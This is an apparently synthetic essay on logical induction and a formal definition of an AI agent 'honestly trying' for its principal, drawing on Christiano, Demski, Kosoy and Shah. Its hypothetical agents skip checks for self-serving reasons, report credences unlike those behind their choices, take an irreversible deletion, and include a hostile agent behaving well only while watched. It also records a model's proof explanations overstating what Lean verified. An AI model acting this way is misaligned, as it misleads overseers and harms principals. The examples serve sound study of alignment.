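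Self-Trust avoids this obstacle by requiring much less. It concerns credences instead of proofs, allows an error that vanishes only in the limit, and blurs the condition on later beliefs. A logical inductor also comes to trust its theory in a limited way. If the theory is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that the theory has no contradiction provable in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases.

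Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is not impressive by itself, because a method that presumes every theory consistent until it finds a contradiction would do the same. But that method could treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. If an efficient program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

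### Why self-trust doesn't make an agent trustworthy

Self-Trust describes how a reasoner views its own later beliefs, not whether anyone else should rely on them. Any reasoner that follows the probability rules and updates by Bayes' theorem trusts its later beliefs. This includes the agent with the dogmatic prior, which never discovers its mistake. There is more reason to believe a logical inductor, because the criterion also makes it calibrated and unbiased in the senses described earlier. But to rely on this, a person has to know that the system meets the criterion and has had enough time to learn.

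Philosophers have studied a condition for deferring to another person, called total trust, which matches the rough form of Self-Trust with an expert's beliefs in place of your own later ones. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity and threshold t, supposing that the expert's expectation is at least t would make your own at least t. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies the idea to delegating decisions to AI. Under standard conditions, adopting an expert's credences goes together with letting the expert decide for you, but this no longer holds if the expert's values differ from yours.

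Self-trust bears at most on whether an agent's expectations are reasonable, which is only one of the two parts of honest trying. For example, an agent might predict perfectly how extra computers would affect its principal's savings, yet care only about having more computers. The principal should accept its forecasts but refuse to let it choose.

### Trusting a successor

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust relative to a particular set of possible modifications. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other in any of those ways. The definition covers an AI agent's trust in its later self. It also covers people's trust in an AI system, which depends on whether people who built the system to a given design would have reason to wish it were different. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere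 when they tried to shut it down.

Demski and colleagues prove theorems about an agent's trust in its own later choices. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent following most decision theories would keep its money. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. It therefore has no need to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay, as an agent that would keep its money might want to do.

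The most informative theorem from Demski and colleagues, which they call a sketch, is that under five assumptions an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its own later choices. The agent needs to know only the rule by which it will make those choices, not the choices themselves, much as a logical inductor trusts later prices that it can't yet calculate. But one very strong assumption is that the agent knows or overestimates how good its later choice will be, which the researchers compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Another of the five restricts each self-modification to a single later choice.

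One proposal is to replace this unrealistic foresight with logical induction, which provides a consistent way to reason about one's own expectations. But an updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent's commitments would rest on credences it formed before it had time to think.

Size is also a problem. A complete plan for such an agent has to state what it would do in each possible state of belief. On any given day the inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be much longer than any of the sentences priced. Sam Eisenstat's proposed modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, adds rules for these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these rules, together with further conditions on how credences fit together, would yield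 a more realistic theorem about trust.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens the assumption about foresight. If the agent's estimate of its later choice may be wrong by up to ε, self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. For an agent built on a Bayesian logical inductor, the follow-up gives conditions under which the average advantage of self-modification goes to zero as the agent learns. The average can go to zero even if large advantages keep appearing, provided they become rare enough, so this agent might still sometimes have a strong reason to change itself. The result also requires the further conditions that Demski and colleagues proposed, and its main version assumes that the agent's actions in different situations are independent.

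### When people should trust an AI

In *Abram Demski*, a profile for a research mentoring programme, Demski describes a move away from perfecting decision theory towards a model closer to what AI companies do. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress in AI, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second. In the 2026 post *what comes with cheap math*, Demski reports on two months of work with Anson Berns that extends the philosophical results about total trust to logical inductors. This gives an abstract criterion for when one inductor should consider another trustworthy. Demski and Berns then tested specific proposals against the criterion, with Demski looking mainly for positive results and Berns for negative ones.

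Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked its proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Demski had not yet read the formal statements, and several times found large gaps between what the explanations claimed and what Lean had verified. A checked proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the explanation and that its assumptions resemble the real situation.

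Demski lists several respects in which they do not. The model leaves out updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that come true because people act on them. An AI could therefore have an accurate record partly because it had brought about what it predicted. The model also covers only outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right objective in training. Even then, the system might learn to pursue something else.

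## Defining honest trying by unexploitable expectations

An agent is trying honestly if it chooses what it expects to serve its principal best, and its expectations are reasonable. If "reasonable" means meeting the logical induction criterion, the definition has two conditions:

- The belief condition: the agent forms its credences by a method that meets the criterion, whatever proofs and observations it receives.
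- The choice condition: the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility for its principal, calculated from those same credences.

This definition appears in neither Christiano's essay nor the 2016 paper. It combines Christiano's idea of alignment with a criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues designed for another purpose. They see the criterion as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" rule, which they compare to the rule John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to support expected utility theory. They claim only that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logical facts, not that it separates honest agents from dishonest ones.

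Demski's agent design LIDT comes close to meeting the definition. The designer picks a logically uncertain variable as the utility, and the agent compares actions by a logical inductor's expectation of that variable given each action. If the variable measured how well the principal fares, the agent would meet both conditions. However, Demski proposed LIDT as a decision procedure, not as an account of trying. A real agent would also be uncertain what its principal wants, which raises further problems.

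### An agent that skips its checks

Suppose an agent processes one invoice a day for its principal. Its fast method gives a wrong answer on 30 percent of invoices, with no detectable pattern. The agent can check an answer, which corrects any error. A check lowers the principal's utility by 0.1, and an uncorrected error lowers it by 1. An audit reveals whether the fast answer was right, too late to prevent the damage but before the next invoice arrives.

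The expected loss from skipping the check equals the agent's credence that the answer is wrong, so skipping is better when that credence is below 10 percent. This agent's credence is 5 percent, so it expects a loss of 0.05, skips the check, and meets the choice condition. But the average loss from skipping is actually 0.3, and the principal loses 0.2 more per invoice than if the agent had checked. Suppose also that checking uses computing time the agent would rather spend on its own projects, which makes its low credence convenient.

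A trader can buy one share a day in "the fast method is wrong about today's invoice". Over 100 invoices it pays 5 dollars, and about 30 of its shares pay a dollar each, so it gains about $25. It doesn't have to know which answers are wrong. It risks only 5 cents at a time, and if the frequency of errors settles at 30 percent, a run of correct answers can only set it back so far. If the agent never raises its credence, the trader's gains grow without limit, and the agent fails the belief condition. (A hundred bad credences alone would not violate the criterion.)

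An honest agent might also start with a credence of 5 percent, perhaps because the fast method made 5 errors on the last 100 invoices before the principal changed suppliers. If the agent's credence is the fraction of errors so far, it reaches 10 percent after about 25 of the new invoices, and the agent starts checking. By then the principal has lost about 5 units, at the same rate as with the self-serving agent, but the honest agent's mistake was like that of the assistant who bought apples.

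A third agent has a credence of 30 percent and skips the check anyway. Its credence is correct, and no trader can profit from it. But the agent expects the principal to lose three times as much from skipping as from checking, so it fails the choice condition because of its motives.

### Being wrong or wanting something else

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, doubts that such a line exists. In a review of Christiano's essay and the discussion that followed, Kosoy gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. If the system makes bad assumptions about human behavior, it may infer something completely wrong and pursue that. One could describe it as trying to do what the user wants but being mistaken about what that is, or equally as optimizing something unrelated to what the user wants. Kosoy suspected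 that which description is right depends on how we interpret the algorithm.

Kosoy also imagined an agent whose prior includes a quantity called the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the agent maximises its expectation of this quantity, any harm it does is an innocent mistake. But unless its prior contains specific assumptions about the true reward, "such an agent can be anything at all". This is much the same problem as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

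Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had defended Christiano's definition as a useful way to separate motivation from competence. Shah thought the system with bad assumptions, as Kosoy described it, was not intent aligned, though the case was somewhat fuzzy. Shah expected the answer to be fairly clear most of the time, given full information about a situation. Shah agreed that the answer depends on interpretation and that one action can't settle it, since what the agent would do in other situations may also matter. But an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe. Shah was pessimistic about making the idea mathematical, because intent alignment "passes the buck" to the problem of defining "trying".

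They also disagreed about how much harm a well-meaning agent could do. In one of Kosoy's examples, an AI called Alpha comes to believe that it is in a simulation run by a malicious superintelligence, Beta. The simulated user would approve some irreversible action, so Alpha takes it, with catastrophic results in the real world. Shah thought this possible but surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction. If Alpha could predict that its real user would refuse, it would be hard to call Alpha intent aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because it would be predicting the response of the user in Beta's world.

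Shah argued that intent alignment would still be worth pursuing if it prevented most failures and was easier to achieve than a complete solution. Suppose you have to say whether 21 coin tosses gave more heads or more tails. Machine A is easy to build, but has a 1 percent chance of misreporting each toss. Machine B never errs, but you have a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time. With machine A, you will be right about 97 percent of the time. If you try to build B and guess when you fail, you will be right 75 percent of the time.

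The candidate definition partly answers Kosoy's question. Suppose a system assumes that people always buy what they most want. Its principal is trying to quit smoking but buys cigarettes every evening, so the system starts ordering them. Each morning it asks whether the principal is glad of the delivery. The system's credence in a "yes" is 0.9, but the principal says yes on only 40 percent of mornings. A trader who sells one share in "yes" every day at 90 cents gains 50 cents a day on average.

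If the system lowers its credence and stops ordering cigarettes, it was merely wrong. If it keeps its credence at 0.9 whatever the principal says, it fails the belief condition. If it learns to predict the answers and keeps ordering cigarettes against its own estimate of what the principal wants, it fails the choice condition. A mistaken belief about the principal's wishes thus differs from a separate goal partly in how the system responds to evidence. Demski similarly suggests that any value is more like a final goal the more an agent holds it fixed and adjusts its other values to fit.

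This works only because the principal answers every morning. A system might instead believe that its principal would want the cigarettes after perfect reflection, and none of the morning answers can settle that. Alpha's belief that it lives in Beta's simulation may be just as hard to test. A trader can't profit from a claim that nothing ever confirms or refutes, unless the agent's credences in other claims are inconsistent with its credence in that one. So the definition makes Kosoy's line clear only where someone eventually observes or proves the consequences of a mistake, and leaves it vague elsewhere.

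### A hostile agent and a sincere assistant

A hostile agent can be a perfect logical inductor. Its accurate credences would help it harm its principal, so the belief condition alone doesn't test an agent's motives. The choice condition is meant to exclude such agents, but a hostile agent may still behave perfectly well if it expects its principal to catch and punish any misconduct. Another agent might like delivering apples and happen to work for someone who wants them. As long as these circumstances last, both agents choose what serves their principals best.

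Christiano's definition excludes the agent that likes apples, because an aligned agent aims at "what H wants", whatever that is, and not at a particular thing H happens to want. The choice condition can exclude this agent only if it also covers choices the agent would make in other situations, such as after the principal has switched to oranges. Shah conceded this dependence on other situations. If the choice condition covers them, the two conditions together seem close to sufficient, though nobody can confirm from a record of what the agent did that it meets them.

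Unexploitable expectations are not necessary for trying in the ordinary sense. If a human assistant always expects errands to take 30 minutes when they take 45, a trader could profit for years by betting that the next errand will take more than 40 minutes. The assistant may still be trying as hard as anyone could, and Christiano introduced his definition with such a sincere and fallible person. Since no human meets the criterion, the definition would imply that no human ever tries honestly.

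One could treat the belief condition as an ideal that agents approach to different degrees, or look at whom the errors benefit. An assistant that underestimates every errand is a bad forecaster, but one that underestimates only the errands it enjoys seems to be fooling itself or its principal. Likewise, if the agent with the invoices underestimates the error rate of every method it uses, even when a higher estimate would get it more computing time, that suggests incompetence. If it underestimates the rate only when doing so saves it work, the belief looks self-serving.

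A weaker belief condition could therefore require that traders profit no more from an agent's credences on questions where error benefits the agent than on similar questions where it doesn't. This fits Christiano's view that ignorance is not a fault of motive. But the theorems about calibration and learning would no longer apply, because they assume that no efficient trader can exploit the agent at all. Using the condition also requires knowing what benefits the agent, and therefore knowing something about its motives, which the test was supposed to help discover.

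### Which traders an agent should withstand

Garrabrant and colleagues chose the polynomial-time limit on traders largely for convenience, but in a standard for honesty, the choice of limit determines which mistakes count against an agent.

Suppose that a third of the invoices are easy, and that the fast method errs on 2 percent of these and 44 percent of the others. The overall error rate is still 30 percent. An agent with a 30 percent credence in an error on each invoice will check all of them, at a cost of 30 units per 300 invoices. Checking only the 200 hard ones would cost 20 units, and the errors on the easy ones would cost about 2, for a total of 22. A trader who can tell the two kinds apart can exploit the agent by selling shares in "the answer is wrong" on easy invoices and buying them on hard ones.

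If the easy invoices are the short ones, the agent should have noticed. If telling them apart takes an hour of computing per invoice and the agent has only a minute, it seems blameless. But a polynomial time limit allows an hour per invoice, because that time doesn't grow with the number of invoices. Taken literally, then, the agent fails the criterion in both cases. Polynomial time is too demanding a standard for an agent that will never have more than a minute.

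A fairer rule would require only that traders using less computation than an agent had available for the decision can't exploit its credences. If the rule counted only the computation the agent used, an agent could excuse its convenient beliefs by refusing to think about them. For example, an agent with an hour to decide whether a plan serves its principal could spend one second on the question and the rest on its own projects. Hacking's test has a similar weakness.

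An agent shouldn't spend all its time on every question either. In the example, telling the invoices apart saves 8 units per 300 invoices, or about 0.027 units each. If the computation costs the principal more than that per invoice, an honest agent would not do it. How long an agent should think about a question, and so which traders it should withstand, depends on how much the answer matters to the principal.

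The criterion does not help an agent choose what to investigate. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". It assigns probabilities to sentences regardless of whether they matter for any decision. The choice condition would have to cover what an agent investigates, as it covers any other action.

Eells suggested that rationality might come in degrees, and honest trying could too. One could measure it by the least computation any trader needs to exploit the agent, instead of fixing one class of traders. The trader that profits from the 5 percent credence needs almost none, since it buys the same share every day. The trader that profits from the easy invoices may need an hour a day. The less computation a trader needs, the harder it is to believe that the agent could not have noticed its own mistake.

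### Which credences count

A market posts its prices, but an AI agent may have no explicit list of credences. Its credences could be the ones it reports, the ones that some part of it represents internally, or the ones that would make sense of its actions. The same agent may meet the definition under one of these readings and fail it under another.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. The simplest is to ask it questions and take its answers as its beliefs. This is inadequate in general because it would miss the beliefs of someone who spoke only another language or answered dishonestly. A second is to assume that the computation is pursuing some goal and ask what beliefs would make its behavior sensible. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it expects a certain line of play to favor black. A third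 is to ask how its behavior depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, one might say that it knows the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that this third way can be made precise, since it involves supposing that a mathematical fact is false.

In a test of honest trying, an agent's reported credences are the easiest to collect and to fake. An agent could report a 30 percent chance that its answer is wrong but use an internal estimate of 5 percent to decide what to check. Its reports would be unexploitable but would not affect its choices.

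Actions can't be faked in the same way, but we can't use them to separate beliefs from motives. An agent that has a credence of 5 percent in an error and counts the error at its full loss of 1 will pay up to 0.05 for a check. So will an agent that has a credence of 30 percent but counts only a sixth of the loss, since 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. The two agents make the same decision whatever a check costs, although the first fails the belief condition and the second fails the choice condition. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the general problem that an agent's outputs don't determine its beliefs without assumptions about how it is irrational, and that making those assumptions amounts to prescribing beliefs to it.

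Looking inside the agent might help, but a large system may contain many sets of beliefs. Christiano notes that one can ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation, such as the part that arranges data in memory. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai asked about an imitation of a well-meaning human that consults a superintelligent question-answering oracle. The imitation carelessly asks questions that lead the oracle to do terrible harm. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want or foresee the harm. When Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah answered that it had no single motivation, but would call this a failure of motivation if forced to choose. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

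The candidate definition must use the same credences in both conditions, so the credences that matter most are those the agent's choices depend on, wherever they are stored. If changing an internal estimate from 5 to 30 percent would make the agent start checking invoices, the traders must not be able to exploit that estimate, even if the agent reports a different one. In Dai's example, there may be no single set of credences behind the system's behavior, and one would have to apply the definition to the imitation and the oracle separately.

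### Epistemic domination

Christiano proposed a different way to test whether one set of beliefs leaves out something that another contains. Let E¹ and E² be the expectations of two reasoners, and let E be the expectations of a third, who judges them. E¹ dominates E², from the judge's point of view, if

E(X | Φ(E¹, E²)) = E(E¹(X) | Φ(E¹, E²))

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of expectations. In other words, whatever the judge learns about what the two reasoners expect, the judge's own expectation of X matches what the judge then thinks the first reasoner expects. Suppose X is 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the judge learns that the first reasoner's expectation is about 0.3 and the second's about 0.05, the judge's becomes about 0.3. The second reasoner's opinion makes no difference, because the judge thinks the first has already taken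 account of anything useful in it.

A property is nice if it is simple to define and could be confirmed from finitely many expectations, each known to finite precision. For example, "E¹(X) is between 0.29 and 0.31" qualifies, but "E¹(X) is exactly 0.3" does not. Like the blurred condition in Self-Trust, this restriction is meant to avoid paradoxes about quantities that depend on the expectations themselves.

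Christiano wanted a question-answering system that could oversee another program without being tricked. If the program designed a computer with a working hidden backdoor, for example, the overseer should know about it. The overseer's answers therefore have to dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the program. Christiano doesn't have to decide what the program really believes, because the definition covers all reasonable ascriptions, but he admits that "reasonable" is its least formal part.

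One could apply the same test within a single agent by asking whether its reported credences dominate the beliefs ascribed to its parts. Suppose the agent reports a 5 percent chance of error on each invoice, but its scheduler for corrections reserves enough time for 30 errors per hundred invoices. A judge who learned both facts, and knew that the scheduler had learned from past audits, would trust the scheduler. The reports would therefore fail to dominate, and the test would show that the agent's reported credence was a convenient belief. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test can apply to a single credence on a single day.

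The test has a serious drawback as a standard for honesty because it depends on what the judge knows. Christiano points out that a reasoner must know every fact the judge knows to dominate. If a principal knows that she prefers oranges and the assistant doesn't, the assistant's beliefs would fail her test even though the assistant was blameless.

A commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which a judge who already knows the first reasoner's expectation of X should learn nothing more about X from Φ. The assistant meets this condition in the fruit example, because the principal already knows the answer. But Christiano gave another example in which the assistant still fails through no fault of its own. Suppose the principal knows which of two parcels she needs but not what they weigh, while the assistant knows that one weighs 2 kilograms and the other 8, but not which one she needs. The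 assistant therefore expects the needed parcel to weigh 5 kilograms. If the principal learns the assistant's estimate for each parcel, she can work out the right answer, so she learns more about the weight than she could from the assistant's expectation alone.

Christiano hoped for a better definition that would not depend on a judge, probably one that dealt directly with what makes a belief justified. He considered this a hard problem on which philosophers had made too little progress. The logical induction criterion could be seen as an attempt at such a definition, since it depends on a class of traders rather than a judge. It constrains a whole method of forming beliefs instead of a single credence.

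Domination also depends on how a reasoner reaches its expectations. Two programs might give the same correct estimate, one because it worked the number out and the other because someone wrote it into the code. A judge might trust only the first. Demski's universal version of the criterion reflects a similar concern, since it rules out a program that only replays saved prices.

### Regret instead of bets

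In a separate discussion with Demski, Kosoy questioned why exploitability should matter if nobody can make the trades. The principal's losses come from the agent's bad answers, not from trades. Kosoy thinks that standards for beliefs should follow from standards for good decisions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes Kosoy's approach as "desiderata-first", meaning that one first writes down precise criteria that would make any algorithm satisfying them safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. The candidate definition has the same form, but Kosoy's preferred criteria are regret bounds. Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with some better policy, and a regret bound is a theorem that limits that loss.

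Exploitability and regret can come apart completely, as four agents with the original invoices show. The regret here is measured against checking every answer.

| Credence in error | Choice | Trader's gain per 100 invoices | Regret per 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Check | $0 | 0 |
| 12% | Check | $18 | 0 |
| 5% | Skip | $25 | 20 |
| 30% | Skip | $0 | 20 |

The case of the agent with a credence of 12 percent supports Kosoy's complaint, because a trader can exploit the agent forever even though the agent makes the right choice every time and its principal loses nothing.

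Demski accepted that this was a weakness and wanted a formal connection to more practical criteria. Still, the betting approach implies many properties that seem desirable for other reasons, and Demski considered this strong evidence for it. The approach also leaves open how a reasoner changes its mind. People sometimes sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, although they can't name anything new they have learned. In ordinary Bayesian theory, this is rational only if they have some hidden evidence. The logical induction criterion allows such a change as long as no trader in the chosen class can exploit the reasoner.

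The invoice example yields part of the connection that Demski wanted. An agent that meets both conditions skips the check on days when its credence in an error is below 10 percent. If there are infinitely many such days, Unbiasedness From Feedback implies that its average credence on them and the frequency of errors converge. In the long run, then, at most 10 percent of the unchecked answers are wrong, so skipping costs no more on average than checking would have. By the same argument, on the days when the agent checks, checking costs no more on average than skipping would have. So in the long run the agent does at least as well, on average, as one that always checks or one that never does. The argument requires audits that reveal errors whether or not the agent checked, but in many decisions the agent never learns what the other action would have done.

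Regret bounds rely on assumptions too. Kosoy's version measures the agent's success by the user's beliefs and preferences, and it guarantees nothing if those are too complex for the agent to model. Kosoy therefore proposed a second measure, "dangerousness", which compares two cases. In one, a fairly safe baseline policy is followed until some event, such as the arrival of a better AI. In the other, the agent's learning algorithm is followed until the same event. After the event, both cases switch to whatever policy is best by the user's beliefs and preferences. Dangerousness is the expected utility of the baseline case minus that of the algorithm case. If the baseline is to check every invoice and the event comes after 100 of them, an agent that never checks has a dangerousness of −10 − (−30) = 20. Because of the final switch, the measure also counts any lasting damage to what a later AI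 could achieve.

Shah asked whether Kosoy's approach also depended entirely on its assumptions about the agent's prior. Kosoy replied that a regret bound shows whether a set of assumptions is sufficient for safety, but that science and common sense are needed to establish whether the assumptions are realistic.

Neither of Kosoy's measures distinguishes the two agents that skip their checks, since the principal loses 20 units with either one. Kosoy might see no need to distinguish them, because the harm is the same. But a principal who wants to stop the losses would have to treat the two agents differently. Better use of the audits would fix the agent whose credence is 5 percent. It wouldn't change the agent that already expects 30 errors in every hundred and skips the checks anyway.

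## What the criterion permits over any finite stretch

A principal who audits an agent has only a finite record, whether it covers a hundred invoices or a million, and no finite record can violate the logical induction criterion. This follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Closure under Finite Perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if someone ruined its beliefs on the 23rd day by setting the price of every sentence to zero.

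To see why, suppose that an efficiently computable trader exploits the original market. A copy of this trader can exploit the altered one. Wherever the original trader's formulas refer to a price from an altered day, the copy uses the old price instead, so it buys and sells the same numbers of shares. Only the amounts it pays and receives on the altered days differ. If it trades 10 shares on day 23, the new prices change its wealth by at most 10 dollars, because no price can move by more than a dollar, and that difference never grows. So if the original trader has limited plausible losses and unlimited plausible gains, the copy does too. The same argument works in the other direction.

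Any finite record of credences, however foolish or self-serving, can be extended into a logical inductor by using a logical inductor's prices from the next day on. Even the most sensible record fails the criterion if its continuation prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A finite record therefore can't show whether an agent meets the criterion.

An advantage of this tolerance is that a logical inductor can recover after wrongly giving a claim credence 0, whereas a reasoner who revises beliefs only by Bayes' theorem can never raise that credence again. But the recovery may come too late for someone who had to act on day 23.

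### A decision that can't be undone

Suppose an agent must decide whether to delete its principal's old archive. If the backup is complete, deleting the archive saves 1 unit in storage costs. If the backup is incomplete, the principal permanently loses records worth 50 units. The agent has credence 0.99 that the backup is complete, so deletion has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, compared with 0 for keeping the archive. The agent deletes the archive, and the backup turns out to be incomplete.

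A trader who sold one share in "the backup is complete" for 99 cents gains 99 cents. There is only one archive, so the trader can't repeat the bet. A trader who sold a million shares would gain 990,000 dollars, but that is still a limited amount, so neither trader exploits the market. The criterion doesn't distinguish whether the agent's credence was reasonable or entirely made up. Yet a slight exaggeration could have determined whether the agent kept the archive, since it would have done so at any credence below 50/51, or about 0.98.

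If the agent made a similar decision every day and was always this overconfident, it would violate the criterion under the conditions described earlier. To satisfy the criterion, it would have to improve eventually, but the criterion doesn't limit how long that can take.

### How long learning may take

Most theorems about logical inductors hold "for all large n" but give no bound on how large n must be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any sentence φ and margin ε and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. Such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

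The method is to search for a proof of φ while checking its price against f for smaller and smaller margins. Suppose f gives day 10,000 as the day by which a provable φ must be priced within 0.01 of a dollar. If the price is 97 cents on day 10,001, then φ can't be provable. If φ has a proof, the search eventually finds it. If it has none, another theorem in the paper guarantees that its price settles below a dollar, so for some margin the price will be too low after the day f gives. Either the proof search or the price check always ends, so the procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable. No procedure can do this for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so f can't exist.

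This means no logical inductor can have a single computable deadline for all sentences. Deadlines for particular families of sentences, and other kinds of bound, are still possible. One such bound follows from the construction of the algorithm described earlier, although this is an inference and not one of the paper's theorems.

Suppose a trader starts once the deductive process has released φ. It buys one share each day the price is 99 cents or less, and tapers its purchases to nothing just above that price. It gains at least a cent on each full share. The trading firm can gain at most 1 dollar in total, and its other traders can cost it at most 2 dollars, so this trader's weighted gains can't exceed 3 dollars. If the trader is tenth on the list and has a loss limit of 1 dollar, its weight is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, so its unweighted gains can't exceed 6,144 dollars. The price of φ can therefore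 be 99 cents or less on at most 614,400 days after the trader starts.

This limits the number of bad days but not when they occur. The limit is also high, rising to about 8 × 10³² days for the hundredth trader on the list. Still, the algorithm provides this finite guarantee and the criterion alone does not, since one could ruin a logical inductor's prices for any finite number of days without violating the criterion.

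### Probabilities that exist only in the limit

Mercier and colleagues argue that a probability we can compute only in the limit is of little use to us. To construct a function that assigns such probabilities, they go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. Averaging several such functions can give probabilities between 0 and 1.

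No program can tell for every sentence whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none until it finds one, and then revise its answers. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely many times, so it is right in the limit. However, nobody using the program can tell at any given time whether an answer is final, or even whether it is too high or too low.

One objection is that statisticians also rely on results about limits. A reply is that statisticians know how fast their estimates converge. For example, the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is within one percentage point of a half about 95 percent of the time. Probabilities that are computable only in the limit come with no such guarantee.

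Their theorems concern functions that give every sentence in a language containing arithmetic a single, fixed probability. They cover two kinds:

- A Gaifman–Snir function gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and obeys the addition rule for incompatible sentences. The probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probability that one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function.
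- A deductively closed function gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and adds the probabilities of sentences that the theory proves incompatible. Some of these functions are computable in the limit, but none is computable. No program can even approach all the probabilities from below, or all of them from above.

No program can compute a deductively closed function, for the reason given earlier about the limiting prices P∞. Such a program could be used to decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently, by going through the sentences in order and choosing each sentence or its negation so that the probability of all the choices together stayed above zero.

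The theorems apply to P∞, which a logical inductor's daily prices compute in the limit, but not to the daily prices themselves, which are computable and not fully coherent.

The argument about usefulness applies here in part. It works against recommending a logical inductor for its limiting beliefs, because no one can tell from today's price of φ how far away P∞(φ) is, or in which direction. But an agent acts on today's prices and never needs P∞, and theorems such as Provability Induction and Unbiasedness From Feedback constrain those prices directly. These theorems also hold only in the limit, without a general rate, and Mercier and colleagues objected to the lack of a rate. Their objection therefore applies to the guarantees about daily prices, even though their theorems don't apply to the prices themselves.

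They don't discuss logical induction, but end by asking for a computable function that learns logic. One of their suggestions is to allow inconsistent worlds and require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. The plausible worlds of logical induction are similar, since they can contradict arithmetic but must handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

### Judging the method

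One reply to these difficulties is to judge how an agent forms its credences instead of the credences it has posted. The candidate definition of honest trying already does this, since its belief condition applies to a method. Suppose an archive's backup is incomplete, but two agents each have credence 0.99 that it is complete. The first agent has this credence because 99 of the last 100 similar backups were complete. The second has it because its program returns 0.99 whenever deleting something would free up space for its own projects. Reading the two programs, or running them on other cases, would show that the agents form their credences differently.

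Even the universal version of the criterion doesn't rule out biased credences over a finite stretch. For example, a developer could modify Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm so that, for the first million days, it returns 0.99 for any claim that favors the agent. Because this changes the prices on only finitely many days, the altered program still meets the criterion for every deductive process. Anyone who read the program would object to the added instruction, but they would need some other standard to justify the objection, such as a limit on how badly a method may do early on.

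### A fixed list of tests

Defensive forecasting provides such limits, at the price of checking only a fixed list of possible errors. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method in *Defensive forecasting*, and Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give an elementary account. In each round t, a forecaster sees a description xₜ of the case, announces a probability pₜ, and then learns the outcome yₜ, which is 1 or 0. Before the first round, someone chooses a list of tests Φ₁, …, Φ_d. Each test gives every round a weight, which may depend on the description and, continuously, on the forecast. The error on test j after T rounds is

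errorⱼ = (1/T) × Σ Φⱼ(xₜ, pₜ) × (yₜ − pₜ).

In the invoice example, the outcome is 1 if the fast method gives a wrong answer. A test that gives every invoice a weight of 1 compares the agent's average credence with the frequency of wrong answers. To detect errors that are convenient for the agent, another test could give a weight of 1 only to invoices where a check would delay the agent's own projects, and 0 to the rest.

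The forecaster can guarantee that

√(error₁² + … + error_d²) ≤ M/√T,

where M is the largest value that √(Φ₁² + … + Φ_d²) can take in any round. With the two tests just described, M is √2, so after 20,000 invoices neither error can exceed √2/√20,000 = 0.01. With 100 tests whose weights lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 10, and the same accuracy takes up to a million rounds. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the outcomes. Even an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can't break it.

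The forecaster achieves this by correcting for its past errors. Suppose the only test gives every round a weight of 1, and let S be the sum of the differences y − p so far. If S is above zero, the forecasts have been too low, so the forecaster announces 1. Otherwise it announces 0. The next difference then can't move S further from zero unless S is already zero, so S² grows by at most 1 per round. After T rounds, |S| is at most √T, so the average error is at most 1/√T in size.

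With several tests, the forecaster calculates a similar sum for each forecast p it might make. A past error counts for more in this sum if the tests gave its round weights similar to those they would give the present round. The forecaster then chooses p the way the logical induction algorithm would set the price of a single sentence, but with this sum in place of the traders' demand. It finds p by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. The work per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests, so a hundred tests are easy to handle.

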